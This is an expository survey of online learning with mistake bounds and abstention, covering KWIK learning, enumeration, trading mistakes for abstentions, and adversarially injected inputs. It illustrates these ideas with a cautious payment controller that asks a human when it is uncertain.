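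The 1/σ term can also make the bound useless when inputs have many features. Block and Simchowitz give the example of an adversary that can place an input anywhere but cannot prevent a small random shift. With ten features and a shift of at most 1%, σ is 10⁻²⁰, and 1/σ is far larger than any realistic number of rounds. Their bound for linear rules contains the logarithm of 1/σ instead of 1/σ. In this example, it guarantees, with 99% probability, at most about 5,600 mistakes in a billion rounds.

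### When no rule fits exactly

All of these bounds assume that some rule in the class is always right. If the true limit has a few exceptions, a finite bound is still possible. Geneson, Li and Tang (2025) show in *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* that if the best rule is wrong about at most η inputs, some learner makes at most (d + 1)(η + 1) − 1 mistakes. Such a learner can remember every input it got wrong and start afresh after d + 1 mistakes. If the best rule were right about all d + 1 of those inputs, the learner would have made at most d mistakes, so at least one of the inputs must be an exception. With eight limits and one exceptional payment, the worst case rises from three mistakes to seven.

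If the exceptions never stop, the learner keeps making mistakes, and we can only compare it with the best rule. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a randomized learner can keep its expected mistakes below M + √(2ML) + L, where M is an upper bound on the best rule's mistakes that the learner knows in advance, and L is the natural logarithm of the number of rules, or d ln T if that is smaller. If the best of the eight limits is wrong 1,000 times in a billion rounds, the learner makes at most about 1,067 mistakes on average. Nearly all of these occur because no rule in the class does better, so a better algorithm would hardly help.

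The mistake bound is much higher under a smooth adversary if nothing limits M. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) gives a regret bound of √(T × VC dimension × log(T/σ)). For a billion payments with σ = 0.01, this allows about 159,000 more mistakes than the best rule makes, compared with 197 in total when some rule fits.

Errors in the feedback add fewer mistakes than errors in the rules. Ben-David and colleagues also consider the case where one rule is always right but the learner is sometimes given the wrong answer at random. If each answer is wrong with probability at most 25%, a learner with eight rules makes at most about 16 mistakes on average, counted against the true answers, however long it runs. For infinite classes of rules, their bound grows with log T, and for some classes this growth is unavoidable.

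### Mistake bounds as a safety guarantee

Balsubramani (2015) notes in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that a learner with a finite mistake bound eventually stops making mistakes. But the last mistake may come very late. Littlestone warned that "we cannot say how early the learner will make the mistakes", since an adversary can repeat one input as often as it likes before showing the learner anything new. A controller might handle small invoices correctly for ten years and then make all three of its mistakes in the week when large transfers begin.

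A long record without mistakes is therefore no evidence that the mistakes are over. Under the Standard Optimal Algorithm, the dimension of the version space limits the mistakes still to come, so an operator who can compute it knows the most that could be left. This limit applies to each learner separately, so a thousand copies of the controller that don't share what they learn could make three mistakes each, or 3,000 in total.

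The proofs also assume that the learner can continue after each mistake and finds out the right answer. Halving works because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, but that doesn't help a controller if the mistake destroys the system it guards. Late feedback also weakens the bound, because a controller that learns of its errors only at the end of the day can repeat the same one until then. If it never finds out whether it was right to decline an operation, as in apple tasting, it may learn nothing from some of its mistakes.

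Even with perfect feedback, a mistake bound gives equal weight to running a dangerous operation and declining a safe one. In the example with eight limits, all three mistakes were dangerous operations that the controller ran. The problem is worse for the class with one dangerous request among a million. Its mistake bound is only 1, but the Standard Optimal Algorithm achieves this by running every request up to and including the dangerous one.

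If a single mistake is unacceptable, the mistake bound must be zero. A learner that must always answer can guarantee this only if its class contains just one rule. If the class contains two, an adversary can start with an input on which they disagree, and the learner has to guess, as in the Heaven or Hell problem. The learner can avoid guessing only if it is allowed to abstain.

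## Knows-what-it-knows learning

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, proposed the KWIK ("knows what it knows") model, which forbids wrong predictions and counts abstentions instead. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) describes it as the first formal framework for online learning with abstentions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, trace the idea back to 1988 work on "reliable learning", in which a learner had to say "I don't know" rather than make a mistake.

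### The KWIK guarantee

The learner starts with a hypothesis class and two numbers, an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The environment secretly picks a true hypothesis from the class, and each round then goes as follows:

1. The environment chooses an input, with no restriction on which.
2. The learner predicts the output or abstains.
3. If it predicts, it must be within ε of the true value. One prediction outside that range makes the whole run a failure.
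4. If it abstains, it sees the true output or, in noisy problems, a random observation that depends on it.

The probability of a failed run must be at most δ, and the number of abstentions must stay below a limit that depends on ε, δ and the class but not on the length of the run. A yes-or-no problem without noise needs neither ε nor δ, since the learner can be required to be right whenever it predicts.

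δ covers the entire run, while ε applies to each prediction separately. With δ = 0.01, there is a 99% chance that the learner never makes a prediction that is off by more than ε, even if it runs forever. But the errors that ε allows can add up. If the controller predicts the probability that an operation will go wrong, with ε = 0.001, it can rate a thousand operations as free of risk and satisfy the guarantee every time, even though one of them can be expected to fail.

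*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) relates KWIK to models that assign a loss to both wrong predictions and abstentions. If the learner always sees the right answer, KWIK corresponds to an infinite loss for a wrong prediction and a finite loss for an abstention, so no reduction in abstentions can justify an error.

Like a mistake bound, an abstention limit doesn't indicate when the abstentions will occur. This matters less in knows-what-it-knows learning because the learner announces each one. If a controller encounters something new after ten years, it asks a question instead of making an error that loses a payroll.

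The limit on a KWIK learner's abstentions can never be lower than the best mistake bound. Li and colleagues point out that a KWIK learner becomes an ordinary one if it guesses whenever it would have abstained, and it then makes at most as many mistakes as it had abstentions. For yes-or-no answers without noise, the worst-case number of abstentions is therefore at least the Littlestone dimension. If the payment limit can be any real number, that dimension is infinite, so no KWIK guarantee exists.

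### The enumeration algorithm

For a finite class without noise, Li and colleagues give a simple method, the enumeration algorithm. Like halving, it keeps a version space, but it predicts only if all the remaining rules agree on the new input. Otherwise it abstains, learns the answer and deletes the rules that disagree with it.

The algorithm never makes a mistake, because the true rule is always in the version space and it predicts only when all the rules there agree. It abstains when rules disagree, which means at least one is wrong, so each abstention removes at least one rule. After |H| − 1 abstentions, where |H| is the number of rules in the class, only the true rule can be left.

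Halving removes at least half the rules with each mistake, but an abstention may remove only one. In the example with eight payment limits, if the true limit is $1,000, an adversary can send requests for $7,500, $6,500 and so on down to $1,500. Each time, only the highest remaining limit would allow the payment, so the controller abstains and rules out that limit. It abstains seven times, whereas halving makes at most three mistakes on any sequence. With a million limits, the figures are 999,999 abstentions and 19 mistakes.

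A better algorithm would not help, because when two rules that fit the past disagree about an input, either answer could be wrong, and a learner that may never err has to abstain. Sayedi and colleagues show that the adversary can force all |H| − 1 abstentions if every group of two or more rules has some input on which exactly one rule disagrees with all the others. Payment limits satisfy this condition.

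The same controller does far better with random inputs. It needs to abstain only if a payment falls between the largest one known to be safe and the smallest one known to be dangerous. If payments are independent draws from one distribution, this happens in round t only if the payment is closer to the true limit than every earlier payment on the same side of the limit, which has probability at most 2/t. Over a billion rounds, the expected number of abstentions is therefore at most about 43, with no mistakes, even if the limit can be any real number.

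This controller also needs to store only two numbers instead of the whole version space. For some other classes too, as Balsubramani notes, an algorithm can check whether the rules agree without listing them.

A smaller hypothesis class can greatly reduce the number of abstentions. In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar has n regular patrons, including an instigator and a peacemaker. A fight breaks out whenever the instigator is present without the peacemaker. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who these two are. With 20 patrons there are about a million possible groups, and an owner who only remembered what each group did might have to abstain on all of them. But there are only 380 ways to choose the instigator and the peacemaker, so enumeration abstains at most 379 times.

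### One hazard among N inputs

Suppose exactly one of N possible requests is dangerous, and the others give no information about which one it is. The class then has N rules, one for each request that could be the dangerous one. As in the earlier case of a million requests, a controller that always answers "safe" makes at most one mistake, which is to run the dangerous request.

Now forbid mistakes. When the first request arrives, one rule labels it dangerous and N − 1 rules label it safe, so the controller has to abstain. If the answer is "safe", it can delete only the rule that named this request. The next new request divides the remaining rules in the same way, one against all the rest, and the controller must abstain again. This continues until one of two things happens:

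- The hazard arrives. The controller abstains, learns that this is the dangerous request, and knows that every other request is safe.
- N − 1 different requests have turned out to be safe. The one left must be the hazard, and the controller can decline it without asking.

The controller therefore abstains N − 1 times in the worst case. Sayedi and colleagues use this example, with inputs of n binary digits (so N = 2ⁿ), to show how a problem that is easy in the mistake-bound model can be hard under KWIK.

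Random inputs don't help much here, because the controller still has to ask about every new request until it finds the hazard. If a million requests each arrive once in random order, it abstains about 500,000 times on average. Allowing a small probability of failure, δ, doesn't help much either. If the hazard is equally likely to be any of the million requests, each one that the controller runs without asking adds one in a million to its risk, so a δ of 1% lets it skip only 1% of the questions.

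A safe answer for one request gives almost no information about the next, so enumeration saves just one abstention compared with a controller that memorizes every answer. To reduce abstentions substantially, we must either know more about the hazard or, as Sayedi and colleagues propose, tolerate an occasional mistake.

The same difficulty appears in classes that seem to have more structure. Suppose an operation is dangerous if it has a certain combination of yes-or-no features, such as an external recipient, no invoice number and no approval. This kind of rule is called a conjunction. With n features, a learner that answers "safe" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes. Li and colleagues report that a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. The hazard example implies even more, because a conjunction that specifies all n features fits exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible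 combinations. Every one-hazard rule is therefore also a conjunction, and the learner may abstain at least 2ⁿ − 1 times. For 30 features, the first learner makes at most 31 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may abstain more than a billion times, though the comparison changes if only one of the two kinds of error is catastrophic.

### Linear functions and coins

Some infinite classes are still easy to learn without error. Suppose the controller has to predict the damage an operation would do, in dollars, and the damage is a weighted sum of d features with unknown weights. If an operation with features [1, 1, 1] does $3 of damage and one with [1, 0, 0] does $1, then one with [0, 1, 1] must do $2, since its features are the difference between the other two. The controller can work this out without knowing all three weights. It cannot determine the damage for [0, 0, 1], which is not a linear combination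 of operations it has seen, so it abstains.

Each abstention adds a list of features that is not a linear combination of the lists already added. With d features, there can be at most d such lists, so the controller abstains at most d times. With 50 features, for example, it needs at most 50 answers, no matter how long it runs or who picks the operations.

This relies on seeing the exact damage. If the controller learned only whether the damage exceeded an unknown limit, the problem would include the real-valued payment limits as a special case, and no finite number of abstentions would be enough. Noise also increases the number of abstentions needed. According to Li and colleagues, the best known bound for noisy linear functions was of order d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors.

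A simple noisy problem for a knows-what-it-knows learner is to estimate a coin's probability of heads. The learner abstains at first, then predicts the share of heads it has seen. To be within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, it needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tosses, or about 18,400 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

If heads stands for a catastrophe, this is a poor method, because each toss means running an operation that may go wrong. Estimating the risk to within one in a million would take 1.8 trillion tosses by the same formula, although by the rule of three about three million are enough if none comes up heads. The guarantee also covers only the estimate, so a controller can correctly predict a 2% chance of disaster, run the operation and cause one without breaking any KWIK rule.

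### From exploring to asking

Li and colleagues developed KWIK for reinforcement learning, where an agent's choices affect its inputs. The KWIK guarantee covers such an agent because it allows any sequence of inputs, while a guarantee for inputs from a fixed distribution would not cover it.

"Knows What It Knows: A Framework for Self-Aware Learning" gives the example of an agent that repeatedly travels from a start to a goal along one of three paths and tries to minimize the total cost. The cost of each step is a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights. On the first trip, the agent takes the middle path, which has a total cost of 13. An ordinary regression can fit the observed step costs perfectly and still estimate 14 for both of the other paths. The agent then takes the middle path forever, although the top path has a cost of only 12. A KWIK agent can calculate that the bottom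 path has a cost above 13, but the top path includes a type of step whose cost it cannot calculate. It provisionally assumes that this step has zero cost, tries the path and learns that its total cost is the lowest.

Earlier algorithms had used the same principle. Rmax, for example, separates the parts of its environment that it has measured accurately from those it has not, and encourages the agent to visit the unknown parts. This limits how many times the agent acts badly, because the agent learns something from every visit to an unknown part and the number of unknown parts is finite.

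An agent that assumes the best about anything unknown will seek out the operations whose effects it cannot predict, which is the wrong response to uncertainty for a controller that could wipe a database. With a limit of B abstentions, such a controller may try up to B operations it doesn't understand, and any of them could be catastrophic. If it stops and asks instead, it will ask at most B questions.

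The theorem is the same in both cases because the KWIK model requires only that the learner see the answer after abstaining, from any source. The Heaven or Hell problem has two hypotheses, so one abstention is enough to identify the correct one. But an exploring agent gets the answer by choosing an action and may end up in hell, while a cautious agent has to get it from someone who already knows it. If nobody does, and abstaining reveals nothing, the enumeration algorithm can never delete a rule and will abstain on the same requests forever.

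Li and colleagues suggested that KWIK's explicit predictions of certainty could help with decisions where mistakes have serious consequences, including the control of machines whose behavior is only partly known.

### When the true rule is missing from the class

The main objection to KWIK is that it assumes realizability, that is, that one of the learner's rules is correct. The learner's certainty means only that all its rules agree, and they may all be wrong.

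Another example from Li and colleagues shows how this can happen. A learner sees that an input of 2 gives an output of 2, and that an input of 8 gives an output of 4. If its class contains only straight lines, just one line fits, so the learner confidently predicts 5/3 for an input of 1. But suppose the output is the distance from an unknown point. That point must be 4, so the correct output is 3. The learner never discovers its error, because it sees correct outputs only after abstaining. A learner that considered both classes would abstain, because their predictions differ.

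The formal model makes this failure hard to notice. Li and colleagues require the limit on abstentions to hold even when the true hypothesis is outside the class, though the predictions need not be accurate then. A controller with the wrong class would therefore stop abstaining by the time it reached the limit and go on to make errors. The enumeration algorithm detects the problem only if the answers it receives rule out every hypothesis, which may never happen.

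Adding exceptions to the class would remedy this, but it can require far more abstentions. Suppose the controller has a rule for N possible requests that is correct except possibly on one of them. Any request it hasn't yet checked could be the exception, so it may have to abstain on all N, as in the one-hazard problem. In the mistake-bound model, by contrast, one exception raised the worst case for eight payment limits only from three mistakes to seven.

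Li and colleagues left open the case where the hypothesis class does not contain the true hypothesis. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, addressed it by allowing the class to represent the environment with some error. They prove that an efficient learner of this "agnostic" kind still gives an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but find that learning can be substantially slower, even on simple problems. Allowing error is also a problem when mistakes can be catastrophic. A small error in a predicted travel cost may not matter, but a yes-or-no rule with a small error is wrong about some inputs, and one of those could be the request that wipes the database.

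A learner can also start with a wider class and use the evidence to decide among its members. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) studies such a learner, which predicts the probabilities of the next symbol in a sequence. It starts with equal weight on each of K candidate models and predicts with their weighted average. After each symbol, it shifts weight towards the models that had assigned that symbol a higher probability.

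The learner doesn't know which model is true, so it has to bound its error indirectly. It keeps a list of plausible models, those that have not predicted the data far worse than the average has. It calculates an upper limit on its error from how far these models differ from the average, and abstains if the limit is above ε. The chance that the true model ever drops off the list is at most δ, even over an endless run. The number of abstentions is at most of order (K/ε) ln(K/δ).

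This method handles noise well because it never has to reject a model over one unlucky observation, but it can still need a huge number of answers. Lattimore and colleagues prove a bound that, with 100 models, allows up to about 92 million abstentions when every predicted probability must be within one percentage point of the truth, with 99% confidence. They note that the worst case arises only when a single model differs from the average at each step, much as a single rule disagrees with all the others in the one-hazard problem.

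The true model must also be among the candidates. The method extends to infinitely many models, but the learner then needs to know how much weight it initially gave the true one. Lattimore and colleagues suggest assuming a very small weight, which increases the number of abstentions, or lowering the assumed weight over time. A wider class is more likely to include the true model, but it requires the learner to ask more questions.

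### KWIK in AI safety

In *Reliable prediction*, Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicat (2016), proposed KWIK learning for AI systems in high-stakes settings. She argues that most learning theory gives inadequate guarantees when new data may not resemble the training data and one wrong prediction can cause a catastrophe. KWIK allows any sequence of inputs, so its guarantee still holds when new data differ from the training data, provided that the class still contains a good hypothesis.

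Taylor's example is a powerful but unreliable system that predicts how people would answer yes-or-no questions. It should give a prediction where it can be trusted and otherwise ask a person, whose answer becomes training data. A KWIK learner asks only about cases that come up. An active learner can instead choose its own questions by asking about whatever it finds most ambiguous, but Taylor warns that this can produce strange questions that teach it little.

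She describes a version of enumeration with 100 experts, each of which gives a probability for the answer. If the predictions of all the experts with a good record so far are within ε of each other, the system outputs one of them. Otherwise, it queries a person and scores the experts against the reply. Over time, the bad experts either start to predict well or lose their influence. The method requires at least one expert whose predictions the others can't improve on, though those predictions need not match the truth. But if all 100 experts make the same mistake, they will agree and the system won't query a person.

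Taylor also notes that KWIK guarantees are hard to prove for anything much richer than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors. As the one-hazard problem shows, a class with more rules is more likely to contain some that fit all the past answers but give different answers for the next input. A learner with a rich enough class would ask about nearly every input, so it would save little work compared with having a person make the decisions.

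## Allowing some mistakes in order to abstain less

A KWIK learner with a million rules may have to abstain 999,999 times to avoid ever making a mistake. Sayedi and colleagues propose allowing the learner a small number of mistakes, k, fixed in advance, while having it abstain as little as possible. One rule in the class must still be right about every input, and the learner still sees the right answer after every round. If k is 0, this is the KWIK model. If k is at least log₂ N, where N is the number of rules, the learner can use halving and never abstain.

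### A budget of k mistakes

Suppose the class has a million rules and the learner may make one mistake. When an input arrives, the learner counts how many of the remaining rules give each answer. If fewer than 1,000 rules disagree with the majority, it predicts the majority's answer. Otherwise it abstains.

Before its mistake, the learner can abstain at most 1,000 times, because each abstention removes at least 1,000 rules, whichever answer turns out to be right. The mistake removes the majority and leaves fewer than 1,000 rules. The learner then has to switch to enumeration, and will abstain fewer than 1,000 more times. Allowing one mistake therefore reduces the worst case from 999,999 abstentions to fewer than 2,000.

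Lowering the threshold after each abstention does slightly better. Suppose the learner aims for a total of at most t abstentions and mistakes. After a wrong guess, it may have to remove the remaining rules one at a time, so it guesses only if the minority is no larger than the number of abstentions and mistakes it would have left. That limit falls by one with each abstention, so the first abstention removes at least t rules, the second at least t − 1, and so on. These numbers add up to about t²/2, so t needs to be only about √(2N), or 1,414 for a million rules.

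Sayedi and colleagues point out that this is a well-known puzzle about dropping eggs. You have two identical eggs and want to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives the fall. With one egg, you must go up one floor at a time, like a learner allowed no mistakes. With two eggs and 100 floors, you can start at floor 14, then go up 13 floors, then 12, and so on. When the first egg breaks, you use the other to check the floors you skipped, and you never need more than 14 drops. A learner allowed k mistakes is like someone with k + 1 eggs.

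Sayedi and colleagues prove that a learner with N rules and k permitted mistakes needs to abstain at most (k + 1)N^(1/(k+1)) times. With a million rules and two permitted mistakes, for example, the learner begins with a threshold of 10,000 and abstains at most 100 times before its first mistake. That mistake leaves at most 10,000 rules and one permitted mistake, so the learner continues with a threshold of 100 and abstains at most 200 more times.

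This method counts votes among all the rules, which is impractical if there are 2ⁿ of them. For some classes, a much simpler method works. Suppose there are n features, and an operation is dangerous if it has at least one feature from an unknown subset. The controller sorts the features into dangerous, harmless and unresolved. It declines any operation with a dangerous feature and runs any operation whose features are all harmless. Otherwise, it abstains if the operation has exactly one unresolved feature and declines if there are two or more. Each abstention resolves one feature, and each mistake shows that at least two unresolved features are harmless. If the controller makes M mistakes, it therefore abstains at most n − 2M times. With 30 features, it makes at most 15 mistakes, and its mistakes and abstentions together never exceed 30.

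### The extended Littlestone dimension

Sayedi and colleagues' bound depends only on the number of rules, so it can be far too high for an easy class. In *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, Chicheng Zhang and Kamalika Chaudhuri find the exact worst case for each class and each k.

The extended Littlestone dimension builds on Littlestone's mistake tree, in which the adversary always contradicts the learner's prediction. The extended tree also marks one answer at each branching point for the adversary to give if the learner abstains, and its paths may have different lengths. For a budget of k mistakes, the dimension is the largest m for which some extended tree forces a total of at least m mistakes and abstentions on any learner that makes at most k mistakes.

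When the remaining rules disagree on an input, the matching algorithm can answer "safe", answer "dangerous" or abstain. It calculates the worst-case total for each option and picks the option with the smallest. Once it has made all the mistakes it is allowed, it always abstains on such inputs. No deterministic learner allowed the same number of mistakes has a lower worst-case total.

In the earlier example with eight payment limits, halving was wrong about all three requests ($4,500, $2,500 and $1,500). A learner allowed one mistake can abstain on the first two and guess on the third. Its worst-case total of mistakes and abstentions is still three, so it avoids two mistakes with only two abstentions. But avoiding the last mistake as well raises the worst case to seven abstentions.

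For N payment limits, the dimension is the largest t for which 1 + t + C(t, 2) + … + C(t, k + 1) is at most N, where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from t. No other class of N rules has a larger dimension. The table compares the two results for a million limits. Its middle column is based on enumeration for a budget of zero and on halving for a budget of 19.

| Mistakes allowed | Bound on abstentions alone | Exact worst case for mistakes and abstentions together |
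|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 3 | 126 | 70 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 |
| 9 | 39 | 20 |
| 19 | 0 | 19 |

Nearly all the reduction in the number of answers needed comes from allowing the first few mistakes. A controller that can survive three mistakes needs at most 70 answers instead of a million, but the rest of the table doesn't help a controller that can't survive any.

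For other classes, allowing more mistakes doesn't gradually reduce abstentions. Suppose there are infinitely many possible requests, and up to five are dangerous. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that a learner with a budget of four mistakes can do no better than one with a budget of zero, since an adversary can make either abstain any number of times. With a budget of five, the learner never needs to abstain, but only because it can answer "safe" every time until it has run all five dangerous requests. If the payment limit can be any real number, no finite budget is enough.

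Exceptions to the rules have a similar effect. If the best rule may be wrong about up to l inputs, permitting fewer than l mistakes can lead to unlimited abstentions, even if the class contains only one rule. With at least l mistakes permitted, a finite class again has a finite bound. For a million rules and one exception, Zhang and Chaudhuri guarantee a total of at most about 8,200 with two permitted mistakes and about 1,100 with three. A designer who wants to allow for a few unforeseen exceptions must therefore accept at least as many mistakes or set no limit on abstentions.

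### A price for each abstention

A more traditional approach replaces the budget with a penalty for each abstention. In *Online Learning with Abstentions*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017) assign a loss of 1 to a mistake and c to an abstention, where c is between 0 and 1. The learner follows the advice of K experts, each of which combines a way of predicting with a way of deciding when to abstain. It doesn't see the right answer after abstaining. Over T rounds, their algorithm's regret relative to the best expert is at most √(2(c² + 1)T ln K).

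With 100 experts, a million rounds and a loss of 0.1 for each abstention, the bound is about 3,050. This could mean 3,050 more mistakes than the best expert, 30,500 more abstentions, or any combination with the same total. Fewer abstentions can also offset more mistakes. For example, a learner that makes 100 mistakes and never abstains has the same loss as one that abstains 1,000 times and is never wrong.

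Lowering c, the penalty for each abstention, doesn't solve this. As c approaches zero, the bound falls only to about 3,035, because it still allows for about that many extra mistakes.

Weighing mistakes and abstentions on a single scale is reasonable if the two are comparable. Cortes and colleagues give the example of a doctor who can order more laboratory tests before making a diagnosis, where the tests take time and money. A single scale is unsuitable for catastrophic errors, which need a separate limit.

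### When only abstaining reveals the answer

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) also bounds mistakes and abstentions separately, but its learner sees the right answer only when it abstains. This is realistic for a controller that passes difficult requests to a human reviewer, if nobody reviews the requests it handles itself. The paper's example is a battery-powered device that can send difficult inputs to a more accurate model on a server.

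In their model, the rules in the class can also abstain, and one of them always does, so at least one rule never makes a mistake, even if the data are too noisy for any rule to predict every answer. The learner competes with the rule that, in hindsight, abstained least among those without a mistake, and any abstentions beyond that rule's total count as excess. The model doesn't need KWIK's assumption that some rule predicts every answer correctly, because the learner can keep abstaining where no rule is correct.

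The basic algorithm discards every rule it has seen make a mistake. If all the remaining rules give the same response to an input, it gives that response too. If they differ, it abstains with a small probability p and otherwise gives any answer that one of them proposes. Since only the random abstentions reveal errors, a bad rule typically survives about 1/p mistakes. The learner can therefore make up to order (N log N)/p mistakes with N rules, and it has about pT excess abstentions in T rounds. For eight rules and p = 1%, with 99% probability, it makes at most about 53,000 mistakes and 10,300 excess abstentions in a million rounds.

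A designer can choose any balance between T^μ mistakes and T^(1−μ) excess abstentions by changing p, ignoring logarithms and the number of rules. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on these powers of T, even with random inputs. Suppose that one rule abstains on a certain type of request and another labels it safe. The second rule may always be right, or it may be wrong once in every thousand requests. The learner needs about a thousand abstentions to distinguish these cases. If it abstains much less often, it can't tell them apart, and it makes about a thousand mistakes in a million rounds when the second rule is sometimes wrong. Their theorem implies that for any learner that keeps its expected excess abstentions to 1,000 in a million rounds, there are inputs on which it makes at least 134 mistakes on average.

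The number of mistakes multiplied by the number of excess abstentions must therefore grow at least in proportion to T, the length of the run. A learner that makes a bounded number of mistakes can be forced into a number of excess abstentions proportional to T.

The comparison with an error-free rule is also less useful if every such rule abstains nearly all the time. In experiments with images and gas-sensor readings, Gangrade and colleagues used 600 trained classifiers, all of which made mistakes, so they had to change the algorithm to tolerate a small error rate before discarding a classifier.

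### Inputs that an adversary inserts

When a payment limit can be any real number, worst-case inputs can make a learner abstain forever, while random inputs cause only a few dozen abstentions in a billion rounds. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model between the two. Before each round, an adversary either lets through a genuine input, drawn independently from one fixed distribution, or inserts one of its own choice. The learner isn't told which inputs are genuine, but the answers it sees are always true, and some rule in the class fits them all.

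Every mistake counts in this model, but an abstention counts only if the input was genuine, in which case it is called a clean abstention. The adversary can insert any number of inputs, so a limit on all abstentions would often be impossible. The guarantees therefore don't limit a reviewer's workload. An attacker who floods the controller with strange requests can make it refer them all to a human without affecting its score.

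For payment limits, the cautious controller from the previous section still never makes a mistake, and its expected number of clean abstentions is at most about 2 log T. Inserted payments can't increase this number, because their true answers can only narrow the range of payments on which the controller abstains.

Never making a mistake requires far more abstentions if the dangerous payments lie in an unknown band, such as $4,000 to $4,100. Until the controller has seen a dangerous payment, a very narrow band could lie between any two safe ones, so the controller must abstain on every new amount, as in the one-hazard problem. Goel and colleagues report a general criterion for this, called the star number. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains one rule and, for each input in the set, another rule that disagrees with the first on that input and on no other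 input in the set. An error-free learner that doesn't know the distribution can keep its abstentions sublinear only if the star number is finite. The star number is 2 for payment limits and infinite for bands.

Allowing one mistake solves the problem for a single band. The controller looks at the nearest smaller and nearest larger payments it has seen. If both had the same answer, it gives that answer too, and otherwise it abstains. Its expected number of clean abstentions grows only like log T. It makes at most one mistake, but that mistake is running a dangerous payment, which it has to do to discover the band.

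### The weighted shattering potential

For more complicated classes, the learner needs a way to measure how much uncertainty remains, and Goel and colleagues use shattering. A set of rules shatters k inputs if its rules can label them in every possible way. A class of VC dimension d can shatter at most d inputs.

If the learner knows the distribution of genuine inputs, it can use an algorithm by Goel and colleagues. The algorithm first tracks the probability that the remaining rules shatter d fresh genuine inputs, and it predicts only if a mistake would reduce this probability to less than 60% of its current value. When the probability becomes tiny, it moves on to sets of d − 1 inputs, and so on down to single inputs. The algorithm makes at most about d² log T mistakes and an expected 6d clean abstentions. The mistake bound contains d² because the algorithm needs a separate allowance of mistakes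 for each set size.

Blanchard and colleagues later removed the square by combining all the sizes into one number, the weighted shattering potential. Let ρ_k be the probability that the remaining rules shatter k fresh genuine inputs. The potential is

Θ = 1 + βρ_1 + β²ρ_2 + … + β^d ρ_d,

where β is a positive number that the designer chooses. A large potential means that the rules still disagree about many genuine inputs. In each round, the learner does the following:

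1. It calculates what the potential would be if it kept only the rules that call the input safe, and what it would be if it kept only those that call it dangerous.
2. If both values are more than three quarters of the current potential, it abstains.
3. Otherwise, it gives the answer with the larger potential.
4. If that answer is wrong, it deletes the rules that agreed with it. After any other round, it keeps all its rules.

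The mistake bound follows from how far the potential can fall. Each ρ_k is at most 1, so the potential starts no higher than (1 + β)^d. It never falls below 1, because the true rule always remains. Each mistake reduces the potential to the smaller of the two values, which is at most three quarters of the current potential. After M mistakes, (3/4)^M (1 + β)^d must therefore be at least 1, so M is at most d log(1 + β)/log(4/3).

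Clean abstentions are rare for a different reason. When the learner abstains, the two values add up to more than 3Θ/2, where Θ is the current potential, so the sets of inputs that count towards both must contribute more than Θ/2. If the rules that label the current input safe can shatter a set, and the rules that label it dangerous can too, then all the rules together can shatter the set with the current input added. This larger set has β times the weight in the potential. For a genuine input, the average overlap between the two values is therefore at most Θ/β, and by Markov's inequality the overlap exceeds Θ/2 with probability at most 2/β. Over T rounds, the expected number of clean abstentions is at most 2T/β.

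With β = T, the learner has at most two expected clean abstentions and at most d log(1 + T)/log(4/3) mistakes. For d = 3 and a million rounds, this mistake bound is about 144. The older bound of d² log T is slightly lower, at about 124, because it has a smaller constant. But for d = 10, the new bound is about 480 and the older one is about 1,380.

The designer can also choose a fixed β that doesn't depend on the length of the run. With d = 3 and β = 100, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes even if it runs forever, and it abstains on at most 2% of genuine inputs on average. Halving that percentage adds about seven mistakes to the bound. The mistake bound holds in every run, even if the adversary reacts to everything the learner does.

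The guarantee requires a lot of prior knowledge. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, note that estimating the shattering probabilities used by Goel and colleagues in the straightforward way would require a number of samples that grows as T raised to a power proportional to d. For a million rounds, even T³ is 10¹⁸. Blanchard and colleagues add that calculating their potential would typically take time exponential in d.

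This learner doesn't need to see answers after abstaining, which is useful if nobody is available to give them. But it deletes rules only after mistakes, so it learns only by being wrong, which is another concern if mistakes can be catastrophic. Blanchard and colleagues motivate the model with a processor that guesses which branch of a program will run next, where a wrong guess only wastes some computation.

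### When the distribution is unknown

A learner usually has to find out what genuine inputs look like from the same stream into which the adversary inserts its own. Goel and colleagues could handle this only for simple classes, including all those of VC dimension 1, with a total of √T mistakes and clean abstentions, up to logarithmic factors. That left open whether a better algorithm could get close to log T, as is possible when the distribution of genuine inputs is known.

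Edelman and Goel proved that it can't, even for VC dimension 1. Their example uses a tree in which each branching point has many children. The rule labels every point on one hidden path from the root as dangerous and all other points as safe. Suppose a million rounds are divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. In each block, the inputs are drawn at random from the 1,000 children of one point on the path, and exactly one of those children is dangerous. Each new block moves one level down the path. The inputs in one randomly chosen block are genuine, and the adversary inserts all the others.

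The blocks look alike to the learner, and finding the dangerous child in one doesn't help in the next. If the learner abstains, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the input was genuine and the abstention counts. If it calls a new child safe before the block's dangerous one has appeared, there is at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is wrong. Either response adds about 1/1,000 to the expected total on each new child, which comes to order √T over the whole run. If the learner knew the distribution, it could recognize the genuine block and abstain in all the others without those abstentions counting.

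Edelman and Goel also gave an algorithm for some richer classes. It predicts only if a wrong answer would remove a definite amount of uncertainty, which it measures with small groups of earlier examples. For rules that use a straight line to separate safe from dangerous points in a plane, the combined total is about T^(2/3). Avrim Blum and colleagues had shown that an attacker who adds only correctly labeled examples can prevent a learner that cannot abstain from reliably learning this class.

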